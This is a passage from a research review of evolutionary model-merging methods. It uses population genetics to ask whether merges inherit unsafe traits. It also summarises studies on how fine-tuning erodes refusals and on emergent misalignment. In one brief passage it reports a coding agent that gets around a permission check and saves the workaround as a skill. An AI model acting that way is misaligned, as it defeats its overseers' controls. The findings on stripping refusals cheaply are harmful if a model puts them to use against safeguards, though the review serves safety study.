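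M2N2 also changes the fitness function so that one type of model doesn't fill the archive. Each test question has a fixed reward, which the models that answer it have to share:

fitness(θ) = Σ_j c_j s_j(θ) / (z_j + ε)

Here s_j(θ) is the model's score on question j, z_j is the sum of the scores of all models in the archive on that question, c_j is the reward available (1 for questions marked right or wrong), and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In an archive of 15 models, a question that only one model can answer gives that model a full point, while a question that all of them can answer gives each a fifteenth of a point.

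The program picks the first parent, A, by this fitness. It picks the second by an attraction score, which is high for models that succeed where A fails:

g(A, B) = Σ_j [c_j / (z_j + ε)] · max(s_j(B) − s_j(A), 0)

If B correctly answers a question that A gets wrong, and three models in the archive can answer it, that question adds one third to B's attraction. Questions that A already answers correctly add nothing. Behavior outside the test set doesn't affect attraction either, so a specialist with an unsafe trait has the same attraction as a safe one that gives the same test answers.

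For their language-model experiment, Abrantes and colleagues combined WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model, with AgentEvol-7B, which can carry out tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. They gave each method 1,000 evaluations and averaged the results of three runs. M2N2 scored 40.2 on mathematics and 86.8 on shopping, an average of 63.5. WizardMath had scored 74.2 on mathematics and 0 on shopping, and AgentEvol 6.3 and 88.9, so the merged model kept nearly all of the shopping skill but little more than half of the mathematics skill. The average fell to 61.2 without the movable split point and to 63.0 without attraction, though the second drop is within the variation between runs.

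CMA-ES, with one SLERP coefficient for each of the 32 layers, averaged only 49.1. M2N2 beat it by 12 points even without a movable split point, so fixed layer boundaries can't be the main reason for the low score, although Abrantes and colleagues think they were probably to blame. With a population of 25, CMA-ES had only 40 generations to tune its 32 coefficients, which may have been too few.

A plain genetic algorithm averaged 60.1, and its archive eventually collapsed onto a single solution. This is like a completed selective sweep, because every model in the archive now has all of the winning model's traits, including any that didn't help it win. M2N2's shared rewards slow such takeovers because a strength is rewarded less once many models have it. By the r/s rule from population genetics, a slower takeover should give merging more time to separate a skill from other traits inherited with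 it, but the experiment didn't measure any such traits.

Abrantes and colleagues also report that M2N2 preserves abilities outside the fitness function. They merged four image generators, one trained on Japanese prompts and three mainly on English ones. The search scored only how well images generated from Japanese captions matched real photographs, but the winning merge could still follow English prompts. Over 100 captions, the images it made from the Japanese text and from an English translation had an average similarity of 0.787, compared with 0.701 for the best parent.

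This shows that an ability can survive a search that never scores it. The procedure doesn't depend on whether the ability is good, so a harmful tendency could survive in the same way. The result doesn't show that selection helped English spread, because three of the four parents already had it and there were no unselected merges for comparison.

### What later methods change

The first improvement was cost. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025), in *MERGE³*, estimate that a search with 1,000 trials like the original would take more than a month on a single high-end consumer graphics card. They cut the cost of scoring about fifty-fold by testing each merge on as few as 20 questions and estimating its performance on the rest with item response theory, a statistical model from exam design:

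P(correct answer to question i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_i · γ + β_i))

The list γ describes the model's abilities, α_i the abilities that question i calls for, and β_i the question's difficulty. They assume that a merge's abilities are a weighted sum of its parents' abilities, γ_merge = λ₁γ₁ + λ₂γ₂. They acknowledge that interference between parents can break this rule, but argue that the rule works well enough for the successful merges they care about. With a population of 25 and seven iterations, their search scores about 175 merges. On Japanese mathematics, the resulting model beat the parents and standard merges but not the model from the full search. To get one model that does well in several languages, they used NSGA-II, an algorithm that tracks several scores separately and looks for merges that no other merge beats on all of them.

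*EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces random proposals with learned ones. It splits the lists of coefficients it has already tried into winners (the top 30%) and losers, and trains a small neural network to turn losing lists into winning ones. A second network learns the reverse, which keeps the first from giving the same answer every time. Each parent gets a single coefficient between −1 and 1, so the search can subtract a parent as well as add it. After each round, the best merges become the new parents. Using ten fine-tunes of a small Qwen model, EvoGM produced a merge that averaged 0.380 on eight benchmarks, compared with 0.375 for CMA-ES and 0.352 for the base model.

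Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Family*, give every tensor T (a block of weights, such as one matrix in one layer) its own ratio r:

θ_merge(T) = θ_base(T) + (1 − r) Δ_A(T) + r Δ_B(T)

Δ_A and Δ_B are the parents' task vectors. The search evolves 14 numbers that set the ratios, rather than choosing each ratio separately. They include one for all attention weights, one for all feed-forward weights and six for successive blocks of layers. Another sets how strongly the ratios depend on a diagnostic that favours the parent whose tensor seems more important for reasoning. In three models of different sizes, the search took attention weights mostly from the first parent (r between 0.15 and 0.32) and feed-forward weights mostly from the second (0.84 to 0.92). A merged model would therefore be more likely to inherit an unsafe trait from the second parent if the trait were in the feed-forward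 weights. The 27-billion-parameter merge scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 1.4 points above the first parent.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging to Evolution*, use merging only to find a starting point. Their method, MERGEvolve, then makes ten copies of the merge, adds different random noise to the weights of each, scores them and moves towards the noise that helped:

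θ_next = θ + (α / Nσ) Σ_i w_i ε_i

Here ε_i is the noise in copy i, w_i is a weight based on that copy's rank, N is the number of copies, σ is the size of the noise and α is the step size. The update repeats ten times. Starting from the best single parent instead of the merge lowered the score on DROP, a reading test, from 37.0 to 29.8. Because the noise can produce changes that no parent had, an unsafe trait in the final model could be new instead of inherited.

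MERGEvolve also ranks the parents to decide how much each contributes. By the published formula, the best three of ten parents get positive weights and the other seven get negative ones. A parent that reliably refuses harmful requests but comes eighth in mathematics would have its task vector subtracted, along with whatever makes it refuse. (The paper's proofs assume that no weight is negative, so the formula may not match what the program does.)

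Other work changes the size of the search. *Hyper-ES* (2026) uses CMA-ES to tune 960 numbers: a drop rate and a mixing weight for each of ten directions of weight change in each of 48 groups of layers. Song and Zheng report that when the search only tunes coefficients, Bayesian optimisation, which uses past scores to predict the most promising settings, gets similar results with far fewer evaluations. *αTransfer* (2026) studies whether the search can run on a smaller stand-in for the target model. A safety test during such a search would cover only the stand-in, so the full-size merge would need a separate test.

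### How finely each method mixes weights

| Method | What the search tunes | Smallest piece with its own mix | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akiba and colleagues, coefficients | 6 numbers | Whole task vector | Mathematics in Japanese |
| Akiba and colleagues, layer order | 192 switches and scaling factors | Whole layer, taken unmixed | Mathematics in Japanese |
| Abrantes and colleagues | Parents, ratio and split point of each merge | Stretch between two split points | Mathematics and web shopping |
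| Mencattini and colleagues | SLERP or DARE-TIES settings | Whole parent, as the ability formula assumes | Mathematics or science questions |
| Jiang and colleagues | One number per parent | Whole task vector | One to eight benchmarks |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 numbers | One tensor, but the ratios move together | Reasoning benchmarks |
| Wang and colleagues | Random noise on the weights | Single weight, changed by chance | The target benchmarks |
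| *Hyper-ES* | 960 numbers | One of 48 groups of layers | Reasoning tasks |

Even the finer methods are coarse compared with the size of a model. The 960 numbers in *Hyper-ES* control half a billion weights, in groups of about 10 million. If all 1,000 merges in an M2N2 run were in one model's ancestry, that model could have at most 1,001 differently mixed stretches, averaging about 7 million weights each. A search can't take a skill from such a stretch without also taking whatever else is there. MERGEvolve can change single weights, but only with random noise, not by choosing between the parents' versions.

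Finer control would also do little by itself to remove an unsafe trait, because a search that doesn't score the trait doesn't directly select against it.

### Safety measurements

None of the experiments described here measured how often a merged model answers harmful requests, so they can't show whether merge searches spread unsafe traits. Mencattini and colleagues tested their merges on mathematics and science questions, and Wang and colleagues used 13 datasets that range from programming to recognising emotions. Kim and colleagues included TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions and so measures accuracy more than harm. Their merge scored 0.778 on it, and its first parent scored 0.772.

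Jiang and colleagues come closest to testing for inherited unsafe behaviour. They warn that a merge may inherit it from its parents, and they call two of their eight benchmarks safety-related: TruthfulQA and AbstainQA, which tests whether a model holds back answers it is likely to get wrong. But both were part of the fitness function, so they don't test whether a merge inherits traits that the search did not score. A merge optimised for TruthfulQA alone scored 0.441 on that benchmark, compared with 0.425 for the base model and 0.397 for a merge optimised for all eight. The drop below the base model could be sampling error, but it is also consistent with averaging, since an average can rise while one score falls if the other seven gain more in total. A safety score that is only one part of an average could fall in the same way.

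## What linkage means in model weights

Two traits of a parent model are linked in a merge search if one merging coefficient controls the weight changes behind both. Linkage between genes depends on how close together they are on a chromosome, but linkage in a merge depends mostly on how the software divides up the weights, so it is partly a design choice.

### How the merging method sets the linkage

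When a merge uses one coefficient for a whole task vector, linkage is complete, which in genetic terms means the recombination rate r is zero. Even if a parent's mathematics skill comes from changes in layers 5 to 10 and its unsafe trait from changes in layers 20 to 25, no value of that coefficient brings in one without the other.

With a separate coefficient for each layer, any two layers can have different mixes of the parent models, however far apart they are, but all the weights within a layer share the same mix. *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (2026) describes a finer division that treats each tensor as an independent unit, so one layer's attention weights and feed-forward weights can have different mixes.

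Split points are the closest match to a chromosome. Abrantes and colleagues introduced them in M2N2 because earlier methods fixed the groups of weights in advance, which limited the combinations a search could reach. If two stretches of weights are a tenth of the model apart, a random split falls between them with probability 0.1. The chance that ten merges all miss the gap is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A split between them has no effect when w is 0.5, because M2N2 mixes the two sides in the ratios w and 1 − w, which are then equal.

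Separate coefficients can still be correlated across the candidate merges, which corresponds to linkage disequilibrium. By design, CMA-ES builds up such correlations in its covariance matrix C when they go with high scores. Small populations also produce them by chance. Among nine candidates, two unrelated coefficients typically have a correlation of about 0.35, positive or negative.

| Genetics | Model weights |
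|---|---|
| Complete linkage (r = 0) | One coefficient for the whole task vector |
| Partial linkage | Random split points, which separate distant weights more often |
| Free recombination (r = 0.5) | Separate coefficients for two blocks of weights |
| Linkage disequilibrium | Correlation between two coefficients across the candidates |
| Pleiotropy | One direction of weight change that affects both traits |
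| Epistasis | One task vector's effect depends on which others are in the merge |
| Mutation | Random noise on the weights, or further training |

### A two-block example

The numbers in this example are made up to show how the choice of score and the choice of coefficients interact. A base model has a capability score of 50 and a harm score of 5. An expert fine-tuned from it differs in two blocks of weights. Block 1 adds 8 points of capability and 5 of harm, and block 2 adds 2 points of capability and 35 of harm. If a and b are the coefficients of the two blocks, each between 0 and 1, and the effects simply add up, then

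capability = 50 + 8a + 2b

harm = 5 + 5a + 35b

A search that scores only capability sets both coefficients to 1, because both blocks raise capability. The merge reaches 60 on capability and 45 on harm. Separate coefficients made it possible to leave out block 2, but doing so would have lowered the capability score. Random merges, with a and b drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, would average 25 on harm, so selection accounts for 20 of the 45 points.

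If the score subtracts k points for each point of harm, block 2 is worth 2 − 35k, which is negative once k exceeds 2/35, or about 0.06. Block 1 is worth 8 − 5k and stays in the merge until k reaches 1.6. Between those values, the search keeps block 1, drops block 2 and produces a model with a capability of 58 and a harm of 10.

The search cannot reach this solution if one coefficient scales the whole expert. The expert then has a net value of 10 − 40k, so the search includes all of it if k is below 0.25 and none of it if k is higher.

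| What the search scores | Coefficients | Capability | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability only | Separate or single | 60 | 45 |
| Capability minus 0.1 × harm | Separate | 58 | 10 |
| Capability minus 0.1 × harm | Single | 60 | 45 |
| Capability minus 0.3 × harm | Single | 50 | 5 |

If block 2 added no capability, a capability-only search would not select for or against it, and its coefficient would depend only on the starting point and chance. With a coefficient around 0.5, the merge would have a harm of about 27. Real searches may often be close to this case, because a score near 50% on a 250-question test has a standard error of about 3 points, which is more than block 2 contributes.

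### When the skill and the harm use the same weights

Block 2's capability and harm could come from different weights inside the block, and dividing the block more finely would then separate them. They could also come from the same weight changes, which would be pleiotropy.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions of weight change that affect only safety. For each of five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they took the weight changes that safety or general alignment training had made and ranked their directions by size. They then fine-tuned the trained model on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change along the top-ranked directions.

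Keeping the top directions preserved more of both harmful behaviour and mathematical ability than keeping random directions that retained an equal share of the change. If the top directions were specific to safety, keeping them should have preserved harmful behaviour more than mathematical ability. Ponkshe and colleagues concluded that the model is sensitive to training of any kind in these directions.

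They also fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, which is closer to the situation of a useful parent with an unsafe trait. Filtering the resulting change reduced both mathematical ability and harmfulness. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, one filtered version kept about a third of the gain in mathematics (0.65, compared with 0.61 before fine-tuning and 0.73 after) and about two fifths of the increase in harmfulness (1.69 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.47 before and 1.99 after). When they repeated the analysis one layer at a time, no layer separated the two, which makes it less likely that a search with one coefficient per layer could do so.

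This evidence fits pleiotropy, but it can't rule out linkage on a finer scale. Ponkshe and colleagues tested directions derived from safety and alignment training, and other directions might separate the traits. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that other directions do. SAE stands for sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few simpler features. The paper proves that the safety-related directions can be recovered almost exactly from these features, while a direct search in the original representation always leaves some error. The proof assumes that the activity is a sparse mixture of concepts. Even if it is, none of the merge searches described so far has a coefficient for each feature, so they can still fail to separate traits that are separable in principle.

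Whether the cause is pleiotropy or very tight linkage matters more when something other than recombination can change the weights. In the simplest genetic case, the two can't be told apart from trait correlations. *A statistical framework for QTL hotspot detection* gives the correlation between two traits, each controlled by one gene, in offspring of a standard breeding cross:

correlation = ±(1 − 2r)

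The correlation between the two traits is zero for genes that separate freely. Its magnitude is 0.98 at a recombination rate of r = 0.01 and 1 at r = 0, the same as for a single gene that controls both traits (a pleiotropic gene). In *Pleiotropy or linkage?*, Chebib and Guillaume (2021) showed that mutation makes fully linked pairs and pleiotropic genes differ. They simulated populations of 5,000 for 50,000 generations and found that fully linked pairs maintained a weaker correlation between traits than pleiotropic genes did, especially when mutations were rare. A mutation in one gene of a linked pair changes only one trait, while a mutation in a pleiotropic gene can change both.

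Ordinary merge searches only recombine the parents' weights, so they have no equivalent of mutation. A method that adds noise to the weights, such as MERGEvolve, could separate a skill from a linked harm by changing only the harmful weights. The search would favor that change only if its score included safety.

Chebib and Guillaume also criticise a study that classed 44% of genes as pleiotropic after assigning each variant to the nearest gene, because this method can make separate variants that sit close together look like one pleiotropic gene. The same mistake is possible with models. When a layer matters for both a skill and an unsafe trait, different weights could be responsible for each, since a layer can contain hundreds of millions of weights.

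### When the parents' changes interfere

Merges can also become unsafe through epistasis, where the effect of one parent's changes depends on the other parent's. Researchers call the absence of such interference weight disentanglement. As defined in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026), a disentangled merge behaves as if it contained only task vector i on inputs from task i, and exactly like the base model on inputs from none of the tasks.

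These conditions are hard to meet. A parent that answers more harmful requests after training only on mathematics violates the second condition even before it is merged. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), which introduced the idea, found that CLIP, a model that links images and text, came close to meeting them only near the base weights. Interference is therefore more likely when the merging coefficients are large.

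Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured the interference between pairs of task vectors. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, and these scores determine the word's probability. If the two vectors don't interact, their effects on the scores should add up:

predicted score = (score with A alone) + (score with B alone) − (base score)

Suppose the base model gives "Sorry" a score of 2.0, adding A lowers it to 1.5, and adding B lowers it to 1.8. If the two effects simply add, the merge with both should score 1.3. If it actually scores 0.4, the model is less likely to begin with an apology than predicted. Zhu and colleagues compared predicted and actual probabilities over a grid of coefficients and divided the difference by how far the merge had moved from the base.

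On code prompts, this departure from additivity was 8.5% when a coding vector was merged with a vector from training on safe answers, 2.5% when it was merged with a mathematics vector, and 0.4% when it was merged with a random direction. The coding–safety pair interfered more in every model tested, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On mathematics prompts, the pairs barely differed in the two smaller Qwen models and differed by 2 points in the largest.

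The prompt format mattered even more. The gap between the pairs was 6.9 points with plain code prompts, 0.3 points with the same prompts in the instruction template used in fine-tuning, and 12.5 points with a chat template that fine-tuning hadn't used. A safety test that uses only the fine-tuning template could therefore miss interference.

These figures cover only the first word of each answer, and Zhu and colleagues caution that they don't predict the rest of the answer. The figures show that safety training interacts with coding more than mathematics does, but they don't show that the merges became unsafe.

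### Five explanations for an unsafe merge

If a search produces a merge that answers more harmful requests than the base model, at least five explanations are possible. Each predicts a different result in a follow-up experiment.

| Explanation | Why the merge is unsafe | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Linkage | The harm comes from weights that share a coefficient with the skill | A finer division gives a merge with the skill but less of the harm |
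| Pleiotropy | The same weight changes cause both | The skill and the harm fall together however finely the weights are divided |
| Epistasis | The parents' changes interfere | The merge is less safe than every parent, and less safe than their separate effects predict |
| A flawed score | Unsafe answers earn points | Counting those answers as failures changes which merges win |
| Chance | The search happened to keep an unsafe candidate | The extra harm averages out over repeated searches |

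Only linkage is hitchhiking in the strict sense. To test for it, researchers would have to include harm in the score or remove blocks by hand. Rerunning the search with finer coefficients is not enough, because a search that doesn't score harm can keep a harmful block it could have dropped, as in the two-block example.

A flawed score rewards an unsafe trait itself, whereas under linkage or pleiotropy selection rewards another trait that the unsafe one accompanies. Philosophers of biology distinguish selection *for* a trait that causes success from selection *of* a trait that only accompanies it. *The causal pie model* (Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch, 2014) gives the example of mice that escape predators by being small, where the gene for small size also makes their eyes green. Green eyes become common without helping any mouse survive, and an unsafe trait can spread through linkage or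 pleiotropy in the same way.

When the score is flawed, selection favours the unsafe trait itself. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, gets a high task score and stores the workaround as a reusable skill. An evaluator that rewards finished tasks and ignores the violation will keep favouring such shortcuts. The solution is to correct the score, because finer merging coefficients can't fix the problem and might make it worse by letting the search find the shortcut more precisely.

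Several explanations can apply to the same merge. For example, a search could take in an unsafe block through linkage, and interference from another parent could then strengthen its effect.

### Measuring selection with the Price equation

The Price equation, named after George Price, separates the change that selection causes from all other change. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in a form equivalent to

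change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

For a merge search, z is a candidate's unsafe rate and w is its fitness, meaning its contribution to the next generation relative to the average. Δz is the change in unsafe rate from a candidate to its offspring. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if unsafe candidates tend to contribute more, and E is the average over all candidates.

The covariance term is the effect of selection, and the other term covers everything that happens when the search turns the kept merges into new ones. Since w averages 1 by definition,

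Cov(w, z) = E(wz) − E(z)

E(wz) is the average unsafe rate of the merges the search keeps, and E(z) is the average for all candidates. If the candidates are random merges, the difference is the effect of selection defined at the start. The four earlier candidates answered 4%, 8%, 14% and 22% of harmful prompts. The search kept only the third, so its w is 4 and the others' is 0. E(wz) is therefore 14%, E(z) is 12%, and the covariance, which is their difference, is 2 percentage points.

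The transmission term, E(w Δz), can reveal epistasis. If two kept merges answer 10% and 14% of harmful prompts and their offspring answer 18%, transmission has added 6 points to the parents' average of 12%. The equation still works with two parents because, as Frank (2012) explains in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, an offspring with several parents counts fractionally towards each. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) proposed making the same split in computing, using an extended version of the equation to measure how selection, crossover and mutation each contribute to a search.

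Biologists also call the covariance term the selection differential, as *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* notes. It can describe change within a single generation, and *The 'algebra of evolution'* applies it this way to body mass in a wild bird population. Researchers can therefore calculate it for merges without running a full search, by measuring the skill and unsafe rate of each candidate in one random batch. If the unsafe rate is the same for every candidate, or varies independently of the skill, the covariance is zero and selecting for the skill will not raise the unsafe rate in that generation.

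A result from a single batch means little, however. The four unsafe rates in the example have a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so keeping one candidate at random would typically shift the rate by about 7 points in either direction. An average effect of 2 points would need around 46 independent searches to reach twice its standard error. Gardner deals with chance by replacing each individual's actual fitness with its expected fitness, and the equivalent for merging is to average over repeated searches with fresh candidates and test questions.

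The Price equation is true by definition, so it can't explain why fitness and harm are associated. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, point out that both could have a common cause. In merging, large coefficients might raise the mathematics score and also weaken refusals, even if no parent is unsafe by itself. Comparing the kept merges with random merges that have the same total coefficient would help rule this out.

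Okasha and Otsuka propose measuring selection against a population in which every individual has the same fitness and everything else is unchanged. In *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, Glymour (2026) objects that this comparison is poorly justified and that Okasha and Otsuka set aside hidden common causes for simplicity. The objection is less serious for merge searches than for wild populations, because researchers can run the comparison by repeating the search with the same parents and settings but replacing the scores with random numbers. This control is especially useful after the first generation, when earlier selection has shaped the candidates.

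### Where the analogy fails

Genes are discrete, while averaging weights produces intermediate values. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares averaging with blending inheritance, the nineteenth-century idea that offspring are a mixture of their parents. Fleeming Jenkin used this idea against Darwin in 1867, arguing that if every cross halves the effect of a rare useful variant, selection has too little time to make it common. Mendel's discovery that parents pass on variants intact answered the objection for organisms, but the objection still applies to averaged models, because averaging N parents reduces a change found in only one of them to 1/N of its strength.

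Averaging dilutes an unsafe trait before selection begins. If the expert from the two-block example is averaged equally with three other models that match the base on both scores, its 40 points of extra harm shrink to 10 and its 10 points of extra capability to 2.5. A search for capability will then tend to raise the expert's coefficient, which also restores the harm. The coefficient can exceed 1, which makes the expert's changes stronger than they were in the expert itself.

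Gilestro also studied dilution in a simplified model where a child learns from its parents' outputs instead of their weights. He proved that averaging does not change the chance that a sufficiently rare item of knowledge survives. With ten parents, the mixture is ten times as likely as a randomly chosen parent to contain the item, but the item is also ten times rarer in it, so the child's chance of learning it stays the same. He notes that the proof applies to averaged weights only by analogy.

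To measure how much dilution lowers performance, he fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on list puzzles, string puzzles or arithmetic. He then compared their average with routing, which keeps the specialists separate and sends each question to the one trained for it. On hard versions of the tasks, the average scored 0.41, the same as the best single specialist, while routing scored 0.50. In a different model with 1.7 billion parameters, averaging scored 0.17 and routing 0.33. Routing scored higher in all three training runs of each model. On easy tasks, the averaged 7-billion-parameter model scored perfectly on two of the three types, and routing had no advantage.

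Routing is closer to Mendelian inheritance because each specialist's skills remain at full strength. An unsafe trait should also remain at full strength on any question the router sends to an unsafe specialist, although Gilestro tested only skills.

Separation alone also never made merges fail in Gilestro's experiments, whereas biological lineages that stay apart long enough become unable to produce healthy offspring together. He trained pairs of small image classifiers apart for up to 6.4 times as long as their shared original training, each on types of image that the other didn't see. Each classifier got about half of the full test right, and the model made by averaging their weights got 95.5%. Language models trained on different tasks also merged better after 12 passes through their data than after one, with accuracy rising from 0.76 to 0.95.

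Merges failed because of conflicting conventions, meaning that the parents had learned to answer the same input in different ways. Gilestro trained two classifiers on the same images with contradictory labels, and their average was worse than the classifiers themselves by 0.502. Matching up their internal units, which can remove accidental differences in how two networks arrange the same computation, reduced this gap only to 0.497. As he increased the share of conflicting labels, the merge's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03.

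He found a similar pattern in language models taught opposite ways to handle ambiguous instructions, such as "sort this list" without a direction. In three runs at full conflict, the merges scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16, while the parents scored between 0.23 and 0.25.

Refusing and answering the same harmful request are also conflicting conventions. A model merged from a safe parent and an unsafe one can't do both, and these results suggest that its behaviour need not fall halfway between theirs. It might match neither parent, for example by giving an incoherent answer.

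Conflict between parents is also easier to detect before merging than linkage is. Across 39 pairs of language models, Gilestro asked both parents the same questions and counted how often they disagreed. This count had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the accuracy lost in merging. The similarity of the parents' weight changes had a correlation of 0.60 with the loss, but that fell to 0.03 once he included pairs that had trained on the same prompts without conflict. Nobody has reported whether disagreement on harmful requests predicts how safe a merge will be.

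## How fine-tuning ties unsafe behaviour to useful skills

Hitchhiking requires a parent model that has both a skill and an unsafe trait. Fine-tuning can link the two because each batch of examples changes many weights at once, whether or not every change helps with the task.

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe in at least two ways. Harmless training data can weaken the model's refusals, and harmful data on one narrow subject can make it reckless or hostile on many others.

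### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models with extensive safety training, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. The increases were slightly smaller with Dolly. Deliberately harmful data had a much larger effect. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten such examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised its share of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%.

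Both models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same list of harmful requests with a different judge, and compared two ways of fine-tuning on Alpaca. Full fine-tuning can change every weight freely, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts the change in each weight matrix to a small number of directions, here 32.

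| Model and training | Harmful prompts answered | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | 6.2% | 68.6 |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0 |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0 |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2 |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 7.3% | 74.3 |
| Full, 100 examples | 63.6% | 69.7 |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 57.9% | 50.6 |
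| LoRA, 100 examples | 4.5% | 74.2 |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 9.1% | 71.7 |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples (25 training steps) was enough to make Llama answer three quarters of the harmful prompts. It also lowered Llama's MMLU score by 14 points, although Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as limited. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored 28, barely above the 25 expected from guessing. A merging search that selects for capability would keep little of a parent model with losses like these.

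The Llama trained with LoRA on 5,000 examples is more worrying because it kept nearly all of its general knowledge but answered 45% of the harmful prompts. A capability score can't reveal this defect. The same training hardly affected Qwen, so the effect depends a lot on the model.

### Why refusals are so easy to lose

One explanation is gradient conflict. A gradient is the direction in which a training example pushes the weights, and some harmless examples may push in directions that undo safety training. That would be pleiotropy, since the same weight changes would both teach the task and weaken refusals.

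Guo and colleagues tested this by picking the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. A Llama model with some extra safety training answered 54% of harmful prompts after training on these, compared with 83% after 100 random examples. A second way of picking examples helped less, and in one of three models it made things slightly worse. So conflict adds to the damage, but most of it occurs even when the examples conflict little with safety.

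They argue instead that refusals depend on a fragile step near the end of the model's computation. The model still recognises a harmful request, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. To locate the change, they measured sharpness, which is how much an answer's probability changes when the weights move in the most sensitive direction. In one part of the last layer, fine-tuning raised sharpness 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for answering science questions.

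Models do seem to keep their ability to recognise harm after fine-tuning. When Guo and colleagues made a damaged model begin its answers with an apology, its unsafe rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% with no change to its weights. In a model with less safety training, the rate fell only from 85.7% to 34.9%. Ten examples of refusals completely undid the damage from 100 harmless examples. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning also suppressed refusals in models that take spoken input, but left their detection of harm intact.

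Their evidence that the last layer is responsible is weaker. They copied internal activity from the healthy model into the damaged one, one layer at a time, and copying the final layer's output restored 96.9% of the model's preference for refusing. But that output depends on every earlier layer and almost entirely determines the next word, so copying it would restore the refusal wherever the damage was. The smaller effect of copying earlier layers is more informative.

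If the damage is concentrated in the last layers and the skill is elsewhere, this is linkage, and a merge with one coefficient per layer could in principle leave the damage out. A direct test would restore the original weights in only the last few layers and check whether refusals return while the skill stays. The repair also suggests linkage, because further training changed the refusals with little effect on most general tests. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the extra training could have added a new refusal mechanism without removing the original damage.

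*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory of how harmless training reaches the weights that matter for safety. Suppose training starts out at right angles to the directions that refusals depend on. Because the loss surface is curved, training gradually bends towards those directions. In simplified form, a steady sideways acceleration a gives a sideways distance of about at²/2 after training time t. If the loss of alignment grows with the square of that distance, and κ is the sharpness, then

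loss of alignment ≈ ½ κ (½ a t²)² = κ a² t⁴ / 8

Doubling the amount of training would multiply the damage by sixteen. This can hold only early in training, since Guo and colleagues' fully fine-tuned Llama was no less safe after 5,000 examples than after 100.

If the theory is right, the finished task vector contains a sideways part that harms refusals and may not be needed for the skill. This would also be linkage, but coefficients for whole layers couldn't remove the sideways part, because they scale every direction in a layer together.

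### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is at least 50, which keeps gibberish out of the count. The share of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance.

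Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same kind of code presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. A model can therefore learn to write insecure code without becoming hostile in general, which rules out the strictest kind of pleiotropy, where the narrow skill cannot exist without the broad harm. Pleiotropy is still possible inside the first model, because the experiment compared two training runs rather than two parts of one task vector.

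Later in 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced the effect in small open models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on each of these datasets and collected eight answers to each of 168 questions outside the training subject. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% after training on medical advice, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports. The effect also occurs in larger models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

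According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the work of Turner's group showed that even a single rank-1 adapter can produce the effect. This is the smallest possible LoRA, and it changes one weight matrix by

ΔW = b aᵀ

The adapter responds to one input direction, a, and adds to its output along one direction, b. Everything the model learns has to pass through this pair, so a coefficient on the adapter scales the narrow trained behaviour and the broad misalignment together. This is good evidence that pleiotropy is possible, though a larger fine-tune has more room to store the two behaviours separately.

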